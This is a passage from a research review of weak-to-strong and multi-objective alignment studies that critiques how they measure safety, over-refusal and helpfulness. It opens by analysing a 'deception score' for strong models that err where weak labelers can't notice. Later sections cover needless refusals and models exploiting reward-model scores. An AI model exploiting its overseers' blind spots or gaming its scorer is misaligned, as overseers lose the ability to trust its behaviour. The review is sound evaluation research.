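Yang and colleagues count a pair as "known" to a model if, after training on gold labels, the model gives the correct reply a confidence of at least 0.75. This divides the test pairs into four regions.

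| | Labeler knows | Labeler doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong model knows** | The labeler could notice a mistake | A mistake here counts toward the deception score |
| **Strong model doesn't know** | The labeler could notice a mistake | Yang and colleagues expect mistakes here first |

They then take the pairs that the student got right with harmlessness labels alone but wrong once the conflicting goal was present. The deception score is the share of these new mistakes made on pairs that the strong model can judge correctly and the labeler can't.

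In the reward-modeling experiments, nearly all scores were about 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They rose as the student got stronger and fell as the labeler got stronger. The pattern was similar when students learned only from the labeler's choices, not its confidence. Training only on pairs that the labeler had judged correctly and confidently didn't help. Using a mid-sized model as an intermediate labeler reduced the scores somewhat.

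Yang and colleagues conclude that strong models can detect what their labelers don't know and prefer to misbehave there. They treat any score above zero as a sign of deception because, without deception, they would expect no new mistakes in that region. But mistakes scattered at random would also give a positive score, equal to the region's share of the pairs that could go wrong.

A plain threshold shift explains even more of the pattern. The paper's example is a question about stealing electricity, with one reply that lists methods and another that suggests assistance programs. The student trained only on harmlessness data gave the safe reply a confidence of 0.53, and the one also trained on helpfulness data gave it 0.30. The first student only slightly preferred the safe reply, so a moderate shift was enough to reverse the choice. The same shift in log odds would lower a confidence of 0.80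 only to 0.60, and the student would still choose correctly.

Students are likely to be least sure where their labeler was unsure, because the labels are weakest there. Suppose a student gets 1,000 pairs right, with a confidence of 0.80 on the 600 that the labeler knows and 0.55 on the 400 that it doesn't. The push from the electricity example reverses the student's choice on all of the 400 and none of the 600. The deception score is 0.5 if the strong model knows 200 of the 400, and 0.8 if a stronger model knows 320 of them, although the student responds to the conflict in the same way.

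Yang and colleagues checked whether the region just grows with the strong model. With GPT-2-XL as the labeler, the score rose faster than the region's share of all test pairs, and they took this as evidence that stronger models are more prone to deceive. In the invented example, the score also rises faster, by 30 points compared with 12 for the region, but both grow by 60%. A more informative check would compare pairs on which the student was equally confident before training on the helpfulness data. If the student reversed its preference on more of the pairs where the labeler was ignorant, a uniform shift could not fully explain the result.

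Chance may also affect the score, because each result comes from a single training run and the score counts only changes from right to wrong. Training a second student on the same harmlessness labels with a different seed would show how many pairs flip by chance. Yang and colleagues warn that the scores are ambiguous when there is no conflicting goal, because a stronger student may simply have received more wrong labels about things it knows.

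Two later papers keep the word "deception" but define it without reference to intent. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses it for strong models that overfit to a weak model's noisy labels. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) distinguishes a narrow class, in which the student is confidently wrong where the labeler was uncertain, from a broader one that also includes cases where both were confidently wrong. This distinction is useful here because a student can copy only the mistakes its labeler made.

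Yang and colleagues also can't show whether the student made a good trade, because they report accuracy only on harmlessness pairs and not how much helpfulness the student gained in return for the harmlessness it lost. The helpfulness labels came from people, and they leave the case where one weak labeler supplies both kinds of label for future work. The experiments do show that some of the harm from a conflicting goal occurs where the labeler is least able to notice it, which is a problem for oversight whatever the cause.

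### A student that didn't copy needless refusals

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) trained students to imitate models that refuse almost everything. They made these steered models by strengthening the refusal signal inside four small chat models. When asked who Larry Page is, one steered model refused, saying it couldn't help with hacking or fraud. An unsteered copy of each model then wrote replies to 100 harmful prompts and learned to match the steered version's word probabilities. These are the refusal rates on 805 ordinary harmless instructions, based on a search for typical refusal phrases.

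| Model | Before training | Student | Steered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.24% | 3.98% | 96.27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.37% | 2.73% | 94.91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.11% | 2.24% | 100.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.61% | 1.24% | 99.88% |

The students picked up less than 2% of the increase in needless refusals. They became safer, but unevenly. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe reply fell from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.75% to 3.54% for Llama-3-8B, which apparently learned little overall from its steered copy. In the two Qwen models, where safety improved most, needless refusals roughly doubled, from 18 to 32 and from 11 to 22. The instructions were also mostly easy, and OR-Bench might have shown a larger increase.

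The result is only an analogy for weak-to-strong training. The steered copy has the same knowledge as its student, so the student can't learn a weaker model's confusions from it. Li and colleagues also limited training to the probabilities of 50 words and word fragments associated with refusal. Most importantly, the students trained only on harmful prompts, where refusing is correct, so their training data included no examples of the steered copy refusing a harmless prompt. With a weak labeler, the training data would normally include its mistakes on harmless prompts. To remove them, a developer would need to know which prompts are harmless, and would then have little need for the labeler.

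## What weak-to-strong studies of safety report

Most weak-to-strong studies of safety give each model one score, such as its accuracy at spotting unsafe prompts or at picking the less harmful of two replies. The score can show that a student beat its labeler on a particular test, but rarely why, because a shift in the threshold can also raise it.

### Classifying prompts and continuing text

Ye and colleagues ran two safety experiments with GPT-1 and GPT-2, early language models from OpenAI. In the first, GPT-2 small labeled prompts as safe or unsafe, and the larger GPT-2 medium learned from those labels. In the second, the models continued passages of web text, and Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored them for toxicity.

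| Test | Labeler | Student | Ceiling | Printed PGR | Recalculated PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt safety, one labeler | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Prompt safety, several labelers voting | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.373 | 0.627 |

On prompt safety, the student was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than its labeler, and the ceiling was 13.8 points more accurate than the labeler. The PGR is therefore 2.5/13.8, or 0.181.

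A lower threshold for flagging prompts could account for the student's whole gain in accuracy. The data contained 6,421 unsafe prompts and 5,047 safe ones. If the test set had the same proportions, and the labeler wrongly flagged 15.5% of the safe prompts and missed 36.9% of the unsafe ones, its accuracy would be 0.725. Lowering its threshold until both error rates were 25% would raise its accuracy to 0.750, the same as the student's. Its sensitivity (d') would be 1.35 at both thresholds, assuming its scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow equally wide bell curves.

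The true error rates may have been quite different. Ye and colleagues could have tested this explanation without further training by counting the student's errors on safe and unsafe prompts separately. They also don't report the test set's size or a margin of error. With independent samples, a 2.5-point difference at this accuracy needs about 2,400 test prompts per model to be statistically significant.

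The safe prompts are a poor test of over-refusal. The source collections, AdvBench and S-Eval, had too few of them, so Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT for "safe and useful prompts". It produced requests such as describing the cultural significance of music festivals. That request doesn't resemble a dangerous one, so a model could answer it and still refuse a harmless request that does, such as explaining how to kill a Python process.

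In the voting experiment, PGR fell although the student improved. Ye and colleagues trained several labelers on different random samples of the data and combined their judgments. The student's score rose by 0.004, or four prompts in a thousand, but the labelers' combined score rose by 0.006, so the student's lead shrank. Li and Cai point out that beating the combined labelers, beating the best single labeler and matching the ceiling are separate results, and none guarantees another. If the student's gain is real, a developer choosing a model to deploy would still prefer the student with the higher score.

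The printed PGR for toxicity is wrong. By the formula in the paper, it should be

(0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259) = 0.627

The printed 0.373 is 1 minus 0.627, so it is the share of the gap that the student did not recover. The student recovered 0.627 of the gap, considerably more than Ye and colleagues reported. Rounding in the three toxicity scores is far too small to explain the difference between the two figures.

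Lower toxicity is only half of a trade-off, however. The models learned from prompts and continuations with low toxicity scores, and nobody scored whether their own continuations were useful. One passage says that older users are more prone to sickness in virtual reality. The student's continuation changes the subject to a wife, New York City and a black knight, but it gets a lower toxicity score than the labeler's. A model could therefore reduce its toxicity by writing harmless nonsense.

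The examples from the prompt-safety task have a similar problem. When asked how to build a website that automatically plays adult videos, the labeler wrote that it was grateful for its parents, and the student wrote that it didn't need to thank anyone. Ye and colleagues count both as failures to identify an unsafe prompt. Neither reply would help anyone build the website, so a test set that separated harmful help from incoherent replies would label both as incoherent.

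These results are evidence of improvement on two scores. They don't show whether the student reached a better trade-off frontier or only moved its threshold, and they contain no evidence about whether it repeated its labeler's mistakes.

### Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness

Reward models are closer to how developers train chatbots, since developers use the models' scores to guide later training. In OpenAI's original weak-to-strong study, which used its own ChatGPT comparison data, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even when the student was only slightly larger than the labeler. Passing the labels through a chain of increasingly large models had helped with chess puzzles but didn't help here. PGR rose to roughly 30–40% when the study combined extra training on the text of the replies with stopping at the best moment, which takes gold labels to find.

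The gold label in that study was a person's overall choice between replies, so a student could gain accuracy by judging helpfulness better even if it judged harm worse. The researchers didn't use the reward model to train a chatbot, so the study has no refusal rates.

Le and colleagues studied helpfulness and harmlessness separately, using three preference datasets for each. For each dataset, they trained a separate labeler and then trained a student on its labels with no special method. The Llama labelers had 1 billion parameters and the Qwen labelers 1.7 billion, while the students in both families had 8 billion. These are the students' gains in accuracy over their labelers, in percentage points, on new pairs from the same dataset.

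| Goal | Dataset | Llama student | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | HelpSteer3 | +1.71 | −3.06 |
| Helpfulness | Anthropic Helpful | +3.13 | +0.45 |
| Helpfulness | UltraFeedback | +1.74 | −0.41 |
| Harmlessness | Anthropic Harmless | +3.09 | +1.48 |
| Harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF | +4.91 | +0.82 |
| Harmlessness | RAIL | +1.03 | −0.51 |

All six Llama students beat their labelers, but three of the six Qwen students did worse than theirs. The average gain was 1.8 points on harmlessness and 0.6 on helpfulness, which might suggest that students learn caution from weak labels better than they learn helpfulness.

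The order reverses when the test pairs come from a different dataset with the same goal. Across these 24 tests, the average gain was 1.7 points on harmlessness and 3.2 on helpfulness. Students beat their labelers in 22, tied in one and lost by 0.04 points in the other. So the data don't support a general claim about which goal transfers better.

The Qwen student on PKU-SafeRLHF has the most misleading PGR. The labeler scored 87.97%, the student 88.79% and the ceiling 88.05%. The student gained 0.82 points, and the gap to the ceiling was 0.08 points, so

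PGR = 0.82 / 0.08 = 10.25

or about 1,000%. The ceiling got about one more test pair right than the labeler, and the student about ten more. Across three training runs, each model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 points, or about five or six pairs. If the ceiling had got two fewer pairs right, it would have fallen just below the labeler and the PGR would have been about −1,000%, with exactly the same student.

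A student can also have a very high PGR and still be less accurate than its labeler on another dataset. Le and colleagues trained another Qwen student on the same weak labels with the confidence loss. Its PGR was 1,537.5%, but it was 0.39 points less accurate than its labeler on Anthropic Harmless.

The main limitation for measuring a safety trade-off is that Le and colleagues never tested a harmlessness student on helpfulness pairs, or the reverse. This matters because the link between reply length and preference differs between the two kinds of data. They report that the preferred reply was the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in the three helpfulness datasets, but in only 34% to 43% in the harmlessness datasets. A model that always chose the shorter reply could therefore be right on up to 66% of the RAIL pairs but at most 41% of the Anthropic Helpful pairs.

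A harmlessness student might therefore gain accuracy partly by learning to prefer short replies, since many refusals are short. If it were tested only on harmlessness, this would look like progress. The study already included the helpfulness pairs needed to detect the problem, so testing the student on them would have taken little extra work.

Le and colleagues also proposed a method that might reduce copying. It penalizes the student when its internal activity on the replies moves too far from that of the original pretrained model. In tests on the training dataset, students trained this way scored an average of 0.11 points above their ceilings, while ordinary students scored 1.01 points below. To find out what the method preserved, they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers predicted preferences better from these students' activity than from ordinary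 students' activity, but they note that this result doesn't isolate refusal behavior or verbosity. Their only test of choosing among several written replies used UltraFeedback, a helpfulness dataset.

The evidence supports improved preference accuracy for most of these students, but each was scored on only one goal. The results therefore can't show whether a student improved overall or gained on one goal while getting worse on another.

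### Longer training and copying

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the effect of training a student longer on its labeler's harmlessness judgments. They split CAI-Harmless, a dataset of paired replies, into three parts of 4,000 pairs each, for training on gold labels, training on weak labels and testing. The models came from the GPT-2 and Pythia families and had up to about 1.5 billion parameters.

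For a given student, a better labeler led to better accuracy. But when the smallest model in each family supervised the larger ones, training the students for more passes over the weak labels reduced their accuracy. After enough passes, GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, was less accurate than its labeler, GPT-2-Base, which scored 90.95%.

Yao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the student fits the weak labels too closely. Copying would produce a decline toward the labeler's accuracy but not below it, since a perfect copy would score exactly 90.95%. GPT-2-XL fell below that, so it must have got some pairs wrong that its labeler got right. Comparing the two models pair by pair would show how many of its mistakes it copied and how many were new.

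The study also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are right. Larger models tended to be less well calibrated. With longer training, the students became less accurate but better calibrated, as their accuracy and calibration error both fell toward the labeler's.

An overconfident student could refuse more requests than its labeler at the same refusal threshold, even if both rank the requests identically. Yao and colleagues don't test for this because their models choose between replies and have no such threshold.

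Their theory explains why close imitation limits a student. Let *D* be the average KL divergence between the labeler's and student's predicted probabilities, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical. They prove that the student's error differs from the labeler's by at most a constant multiple of √*D*. A student can therefore do much better than its labeler only if *D* stays fairly large, but training on weak labels pushes *D* toward 0.

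For choices between two replies, the corresponding limit on calibration is

difference in calibration error ≤ √(1 − e^(−*D*))

Even at a *D* of 0.01, the bound allows the two calibration errors to differ by 0.10. The two smallest models had calibration errors of only 0.049 and 0.042, so the bound is too loose to show whether a student had inherited its labeler's calibration.

Two models' over-refusal rates can't differ by more than the share of harmless prompts on which they disagree. If a student disagrees with its labeler on 3% of harmless prompts and 15% of harmful ones, their over-refusal rates differ by at most 3 points, while their refusal rates on harmful prompts could differ by up to 15.

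CAI-Harmless may be too easy to test difficult safety judgments. Pythia-70M, with only 70 million parameters, reached 92.45% after training on gold labels, while Le and colleagues' Llama labeler, with over ten times as many parameters, reached only 70.02% on Anthropic Harmless. Some simple difference in wording probably distinguishes the preferred reply in many CAI-Harmless pairs. Students may also copy mistakes on such data more or less readily than mistakes about borderline requests.

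### When the labeler learned a different goal

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used Anthropic's preference data to test what happens when a labeler trained to judge one quality has to judge another. They trained Qwen labelers with half a billion parameters on helpfulness preferences and had them label harmlessness pairs. A Qwen student with 7 billion parameters then learned from those labels through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a chatbot more likely to write the preferred reply and less likely to write the other. In a second condition, the labelers were trained on harmlessness preferences instead. GPT-4o judged the resulting models' replies to 1,000 prompts from the harmlessness data, and each model's score is the share of comparisons it won.

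| Model | Labeler learned helpfulness | Labeler learned harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler | 59.82% | 59.82% |
| Student, ordinary training | 61.38% | 61.49% |
| Student, new method | 64.04% | 63.60% |
| Ceiling | 66.98% | 66.98% |

With ordinary training, the two students were almost equal. This is surprising because Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on one of these goals did much worse than chance on the other. If the helpfulness labelers had usually preferred the more harmful reply, their student should have become more harmful. Perhaps these labelers weren't that bad at judging harm, or perhaps the student didn't copy their mistakes. GPT-4o may also have favored helpfulness when choosing between replies.

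The measurements are too imprecise to show whether either gain is real. With 1,000 prompts per model and independent samples, the ordinary student's gain of 1.56 points has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The new method's gain of 4.22 points is nearly twice its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The PGRs in the two conditions are 0.22 and 0.23 for ordinary training, and 0.59 and 0.53 for the new method. But the labelers in both conditions scored 59.82%, although they had learned from different data. The ceiling's score is also identical, even though students in the first condition had three times as many training pairs. Both conditions may share one set of baseline scores. If so, we can't tell from the PGRs whether the change of goal made weak labels less useful.

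The new method, RAVEN, uses three labelers trained with different random seeds. The student first learns from examples on which all three agree. It then trains on all the examples while learning how much weight to give each labeler. In the image-classification experiments, the student saw no gold labels but usually gave the most weight to the labeler that was most accurate on the new data.

Jeon and colleagues start with the examples the labelers agree on because a student might otherwise give too much weight to whichever labeler most resembles its own guesses before training. For example, a student that already tends to refuse could learn mostly from the most cautious labeler. Its operating point would then reflect its initial caution more than any labeler's judgment of harm. Starting with the agreed examples reduces this risk but can't remove a bias that all three labelers share.

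This experiment partly matches the two-labeler test, since the same kind of student learned from labelers with different priorities. A full test would also need equal amounts of training data and separate scores for needless refusals and harmful help. A helpfulness labeler might have made its student more permissive and a harmlessness labeler made its student more cautious, yet both students could still have won about 61% of GPT-4o's comparisons.

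### Students that score above their ceilings

In some recent results, weak labels appear to work better than human ones. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained small labelers on 30% of the human preferences in a dataset and had them label the other 70%. A larger model then learned from those labels, with each pair weighted by the labeler's confidence:

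weight = 2 × (labeler's confidence − 0.5)

A pair's training weight is 0 when the labeler is 50% sure, 0.2 at 60%, and 0.9 at 95%.

The score is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model scored the trained student's reply higher than one from an earlier stage of its training. The OPT labeler had 125 million parameters and its student had 1.3 billion. The Qwen labeler had 500 million and its student had 7 billion.

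| Anthropic data | OPT, all human labels | OPT, weighted weak labels | Qwen, all human labels | Qwen, weighted weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Helpfulness | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Both together | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |

The students trained on weak labels scored higher in five of the six comparisons, even though the labelers agreed with the human preferences on only 63% to 69% of pairs. One explanation is that human preferences are noisy, and the confidence weights remove many of the pairs on which people would disagree. On the combined data, weighting raised each student's score by 3.2 points over plain weak labels.

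The baseline could also explain the result. Before the preference training, each model learned to imitate the preferred replies, which came from the weak labels in one condition and from the human labels in the other. If the score compares each student with its own earlier stage, the student with human labels may have started from a better model and had less room to improve. Afzali and colleagues make a similar point about large models, whose stronger baselines leave less room for improvement. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that the final replies were better. Scoring all the students against the same fixed set of replies would show whether they were.

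These figures also can't be used to calculate a PGR. The labeler's score measures its agreement with people, while the student's measures its rate of improvement over an earlier model, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. Each result comes from a single training run.

The student trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data is the most relevant to a safety trade-off, but it has only one score, which doesn't show whether it improved equally on both kinds of prompts. Even separate scores wouldn't measure over-refusal or harmful compliance, because they would still only reflect the reward model's preference.

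Confidence weighting could change the trade-off. A labeler that reacts to the word "kill" may be 95% sure that a model should refuse to kill a Python process. If it is only 60% sure that the model should refuse a subtle but dangerous request, the mistake gets four and a half times the weight of the correct label. Pairs in which one reply is more helpful and the other safer are also likely to have low confidence, and therefore little weight. The student would then learn the labeler's habits on clear cases but have little guidance on these conflicts. The published scores don't show whether it resolves them well.

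### Studies that measure both kinds of error

Two studies measure both needless refusals and unsafe replies, but neither uses labels from a weaker model. Al Hasan and Biswas audited existing models, with no labeler or student. In *SafeSteer*, by Li and colleagues, the student's teacher was a steered copy of the same model.

*MACPO* (2024) is closer to the weak-to-strong setup. Weak labelers and strong students learn from each other over several rounds, and each model learns to write good replies that are unfamiliar to it and to avoid bad replies that are familiar. In experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF, both labelers and students improved in automatic and human evaluations. Because the labelers change during training, an evaluator would need to keep a copy of the original. A student could improve greatly on the first labeler but only match the last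 one, so comparing it with each might lead to opposite conclusions about whether it copied its labeler.

Yang and colleagues also trained students toward both goals but reported accuracy only on harmlessness. The table below lists the main results of the weak-to-strong studies that report a safety or preference score. None of them reports both an over-refusal rate and a harmful compliance rate for the same student, and none tests a range of refusal thresholds. Other studies may have filled this gap.

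| Study | Gold for helpfulness | Gold for harm | Both on the same student | Threshold sweep | Item-level agreement with the labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, prompt safety | Labels on safe prompts | Labels on unsafe prompts | Only as one pooled accuracy | No | No |
| Ye and colleagues, toxicity | No | Automatic toxicity score | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's original study, reward models | Overall human preference | Overall human preference | Only as one pooled accuracy | No | Yes |
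| Le and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, separate students | No | No |
| Yao and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jeon and colleagues | Only for training labelers | GPT-4o's choices on harmlessness prompts | No | No | No |
| Afzali and colleagues | Reward model's choices | Reward model's choices | Only as one pooled score | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Only for training students | Yes | No | No | Partly, by what the labeler knows |

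## What multi-objective studies report

Multi-objective alignment means training a model toward several goals at once, usually helpfulness and harmlessness. Researchers in this field regularly score the same model on both goals and plot the results as a frontier, unlike in most weak-to-strong studies of safety. But they produce these frontiers by changing the model instead of its refusal threshold, and they don't set out to measure what a strong student learns from a weaker labeler.

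### One point for each weighting

The usual recipe gives every reply a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, then trains the model to maximize a weighted sum:

total = *w* × helpfulness + (1 − *w*) × harmlessness

The researchers train one model with *w* at 0.2, another at 0.4 and so on. They score all the models on the same prompts, plot one point for each and join the points. To save compute, researchers can instead train only two models, one for each goal, and average their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in different proportions.

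Unlike a threshold sweep, retraining or merging can change how a model ranks requests, so successive points may differ in sensitivity (d') as well as in the criterion (c).

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, came closer to adjusting the trade-off with a single control. They wrote the weights for helpfulness and harmlessness into the prompt and trained one model from Google's PaLM 2 family to follow them, so eleven settings of the same model gave eleven points on the trade-off. When a user asked how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity, the model warned of the risks at both settings shown, but it began with a refusal only at the setting that favored harmlessness. But when training on Anthropic's preference data used mostly extreme weights, the model could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two.

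Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, adjusted the balance between objectives while the model generated text, without further training. They also scored replies from Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on two datasets and found rank correlations of −0.51 and −0.61 between helpfulness and harmlessness, so the two goals can conflict within one model's replies.

### Preference vectors and a test of needless refusals

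Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, used the separate human labels for helpfulness and harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. For each goal they trained one model on the labels and another on the same labels reversed, so that it learned to prefer the less helpful or more harmful reply. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gives a preference vector, which they add to the starting model:

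new model = starting model + *a* × helpfulness vector + *b* × harmlessness vector

Changing *a* or *b* takes seconds and requires no training. Combining five values of each, from −1 to 1, gave 25 models. The main results use 1 for both.

The researchers used GPT-4o and reward models trained on the same dataset to score replies. They also asked 817 harmless questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and had GPT-4o rate the degree of refusal in each answer from 0 to 1. The last column below gives the average rating as a percentage. All results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

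| Method | Helpfulness, reward model | Harmlessness, reward model | Helpfulness, GPT-4o | Harmlessness, GPT-4o | Refusal of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two single-goal models | 1.81 | 5.57 | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% |
| Preference vectors, trained with DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% |
| Preference vectors, trained with PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | not reported | not reported | 69.8% |

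PPO is a reinforcement learning method that trains a model to write replies that a reward model scores highly. It beat DPO on both of those scores, so a plot of the two would show a better frontier. But the refusal rating rose from about 10% to 70%. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, PPO also scored higher on both goals, and the refusal rating rose from 16.4% to 70.7%. Without the refusal test, a developer would probably have chosen the PPO versions.

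The DPO version's results call for more caution, because a move toward permissiveness could produce all of its differences from Safe RLHF, which maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. The DPO version refused about half as much as Safe RLHF but scored lower on harmlessness with both the reward model and GPT-4o. Human volunteers, who ranked replies without knowing which model wrote them, gave it a win rate of 77.5% on helpfulness and 52.2% on harmlessness, compared with 31.8% and 55.0% for Safe RLHF.

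TruthfulQA's questions also rarely resemble dangerous requests, so the refusal rate on OR-Bench might be higher. In one published example, a user asked how to design the escape from a robbed convenience store in a game. The starting model suggested ways to sneak out, but the model with both vectors replied that a game can't involve any form of cruel behavior.

### Going beyond the trained models

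An average of two models usually scores somewhere between them. Liu (2025), in *PEO*, tried to do better by overshooting. He trained one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness on preference pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset with human labels for both. He then added extra multiples of what each model had learned. For Llama 3 8B, the best setting works out as

new model = starting model + 1.75 × harmlessness change + 0.5 × helpfulness change

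Each change is the difference in parameters between a trained model and the starting model. The scores are averages over Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, computed with the reward models released with BeaverTails.

| Llama 3 8B | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Harm (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.01 | −7.52 |
| Trained for helpfulness | 5.74 | −7.57 |
| Trained for harmlessness | 3.10 | −10.66 |
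| Average of the two | 4.22 | −8.70 |
| Extrapolated model | 14.58 | −11.44 |

The average scores lower than each specialist on that specialist's own goal, while the extrapolated model scores higher. The extrapolated model's helpfulness score is two and a half times that of the helpfulness specialist, although it contains only half of that specialist's helpfulness change. The two changes may reinforce each other. Alternatively, both may have taught the model something that the reward models score highly, such as longer replies, and extrapolation exaggerates it.

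One example suggests that some of the gain is real. When asked about the best way to hide a dead body, the starting model, both specialists and their average gave advice. The extrapolated model told the user to contact the authorities. But this is a single published example, and Liu doesn't report how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Liu tried seven merging weights and, for each goal, six extrapolation weights, which allows up to 252 combinations. Liu plotted the frontiers on the BeaverTails prompts set aside for tuning, which favors settings that scored well on those prompts by chance. The table avoids this problem because its prompts come from elsewhere, but any quirk of the reward models would affect both sets of scores.

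### When the scorer also trained the model

The scorer in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is as close to the training signal as it can be. The method, GAPO, trains Mistral 7B by reinforcement learning. At each step it calculates a gradient for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, each giving the parameter change that would most improve that goal, then looks for a combined change that improves both. An older version of this idea tends to favor the goal with the smaller gradient, which is often the one already nearly met. GAPO rescales the two gradients before combining them.

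The pulls come from two reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, and Li and colleagues used the same two models to score the results.

| Mistral 7B | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Replies scored harmless | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% | 2.06 |
| Trained for helpfulness | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% | −1.12 |
| Trained for harmlessness | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% | 2.92 |
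| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% | 7.70 |

The harmlessness model refuses most prompts but has a higher average than the starting model. GAPO improves on the starting model in both columns, which looks like a better frontier.

Part of a reward model's score comes from real quality and part from the reward model's mistakes, and training raises both parts. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points to any reply that ends with a safety warning, whether or not the warning is useful. If training raises the share of such replies from 10% to 90%, the average score rises by 1.6 points while the replies get no better. Testing on new prompts doesn't reveal the problem, because the reward model makes the same mistake there.

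As a better check, Li and colleagues used a different scorer, GPT-4o, to compare replies with those of the starting model on 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 adversarial ones for harmlessness. GAPO still beat Safe RLHF, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on the reward models. But GPT-4o's comparisons also showed a large difference between two variants of GAPO whose average reward scores were close, at 7.70 and 7.24. On Anthropic's prompts, the reward models scored the same two variants 11.19 and 11.23, reversing their order.

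Gupta and colleagues likewise trained on the scores they plotted, and warned that models can exploit such scores. They had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 replies as a separate check, and their method's win rates were 3 to 15% higher than the alternatives'. To win on a prompt, a method had to be better on one goal and at least tie on the other. This rule is useful for a safety trade-off because a more permissive model can't win by being more helpful if it is also more harmful.

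### The safety–helpfulness "ceiling"

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, blame the training prompts for the trade-off. They had a model answer each safety prompt 16, 32 or 64 times. More than 30% of the answers got the lowest helpfulness score, and collecting more answers didn't produce better ones. They reason that a model can't learn to be both safe and helpful from a prompt if every safe answer to it is unhelpful.

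Part of this ceiling comes from the scoring rule, which barred the judge from lowering a helpfulness score for illegal or dangerous content. A correct refusal of a harmful request will then usually count as unhelpful, however capable the model is, so the ceiling is not evidence of over-refusal.

Their remedy, called MORA, combines a harmful request with an unrelated harmless one. For example, a user might ask how to fix a bicycle and how to open a stranger's bike lock. A good reply would explain the repair and decline to help with the lock. The model writes eight replies to each of four versions of a combined request, and Llama Guard 3 labels each one safe or unsafe. A reward model then picks the best safe reply and the worst unsafe one as a training pair. Huang and colleagues replaced ordinary safety data with 5,856 examples of this kind.

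These results are for Llama 3 models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness at once. The harmless rate is measured on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and the helpfulness win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

| Training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.73% | 50.00% |
| Ordinary DPO on mixed data | 56.15% | 71.05% |
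| The prompt-weight method of Gupta and colleagues | 95.00% | 69.06% |
| MORA | 96.54% | 79.13% |

MORA beats the prompt-weight method on harmlessness by eight of AdvBench's 520 prompts, a difference that chance could explain. Its 10-point lead on helpfulness is more impressive. The paper's headline gain of 4.6 points in the average of the two rates is an arithmetic error, and the correct gain from those rates is 5.8 points.

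Llama Guard 3 was used both to select the safe replies for training and to score the AdvBench results. A model trained on those replies may learn to write replies that Llama Guard passes, including harmful ones it misclassifies as safe. A separate judge model scored helpfulness, but AlpacaEval's general instructions are a weak test of over-refusal. Training on harmful requests hidden inside innocent ones could make a model refuse harmless requests that only look dangerous. XSTest's harmless questions would test this better.

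### Who labeled and who scored

| Study | Source of training preferences | Scorer | Refusal test on harmless questions among the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | People | Reward models trained on the same dataset, GPT-4o, an automatic toxicity classifier and people | Yes |
| Liu | People | Reward models released with the training dataset | No |
| Li and colleagues | Reward models trained on human preferences | The same reward models and GPT-4o | No |
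| Gupta and colleagues | Reward models trained on human preferences | The same reward models and Gemini 1.0 Ultra | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 and a reward model, for the combined requests | Llama Guard 3 and a judge model | No |

Liang et al., Liu, and Li et al. all use reward models from the Safe RLHF project. If those reward models share a bias, such as scoring long replies higher, it could inflate the gains in all three studies. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the studies had used unrelated reward models.

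### Hypervolume

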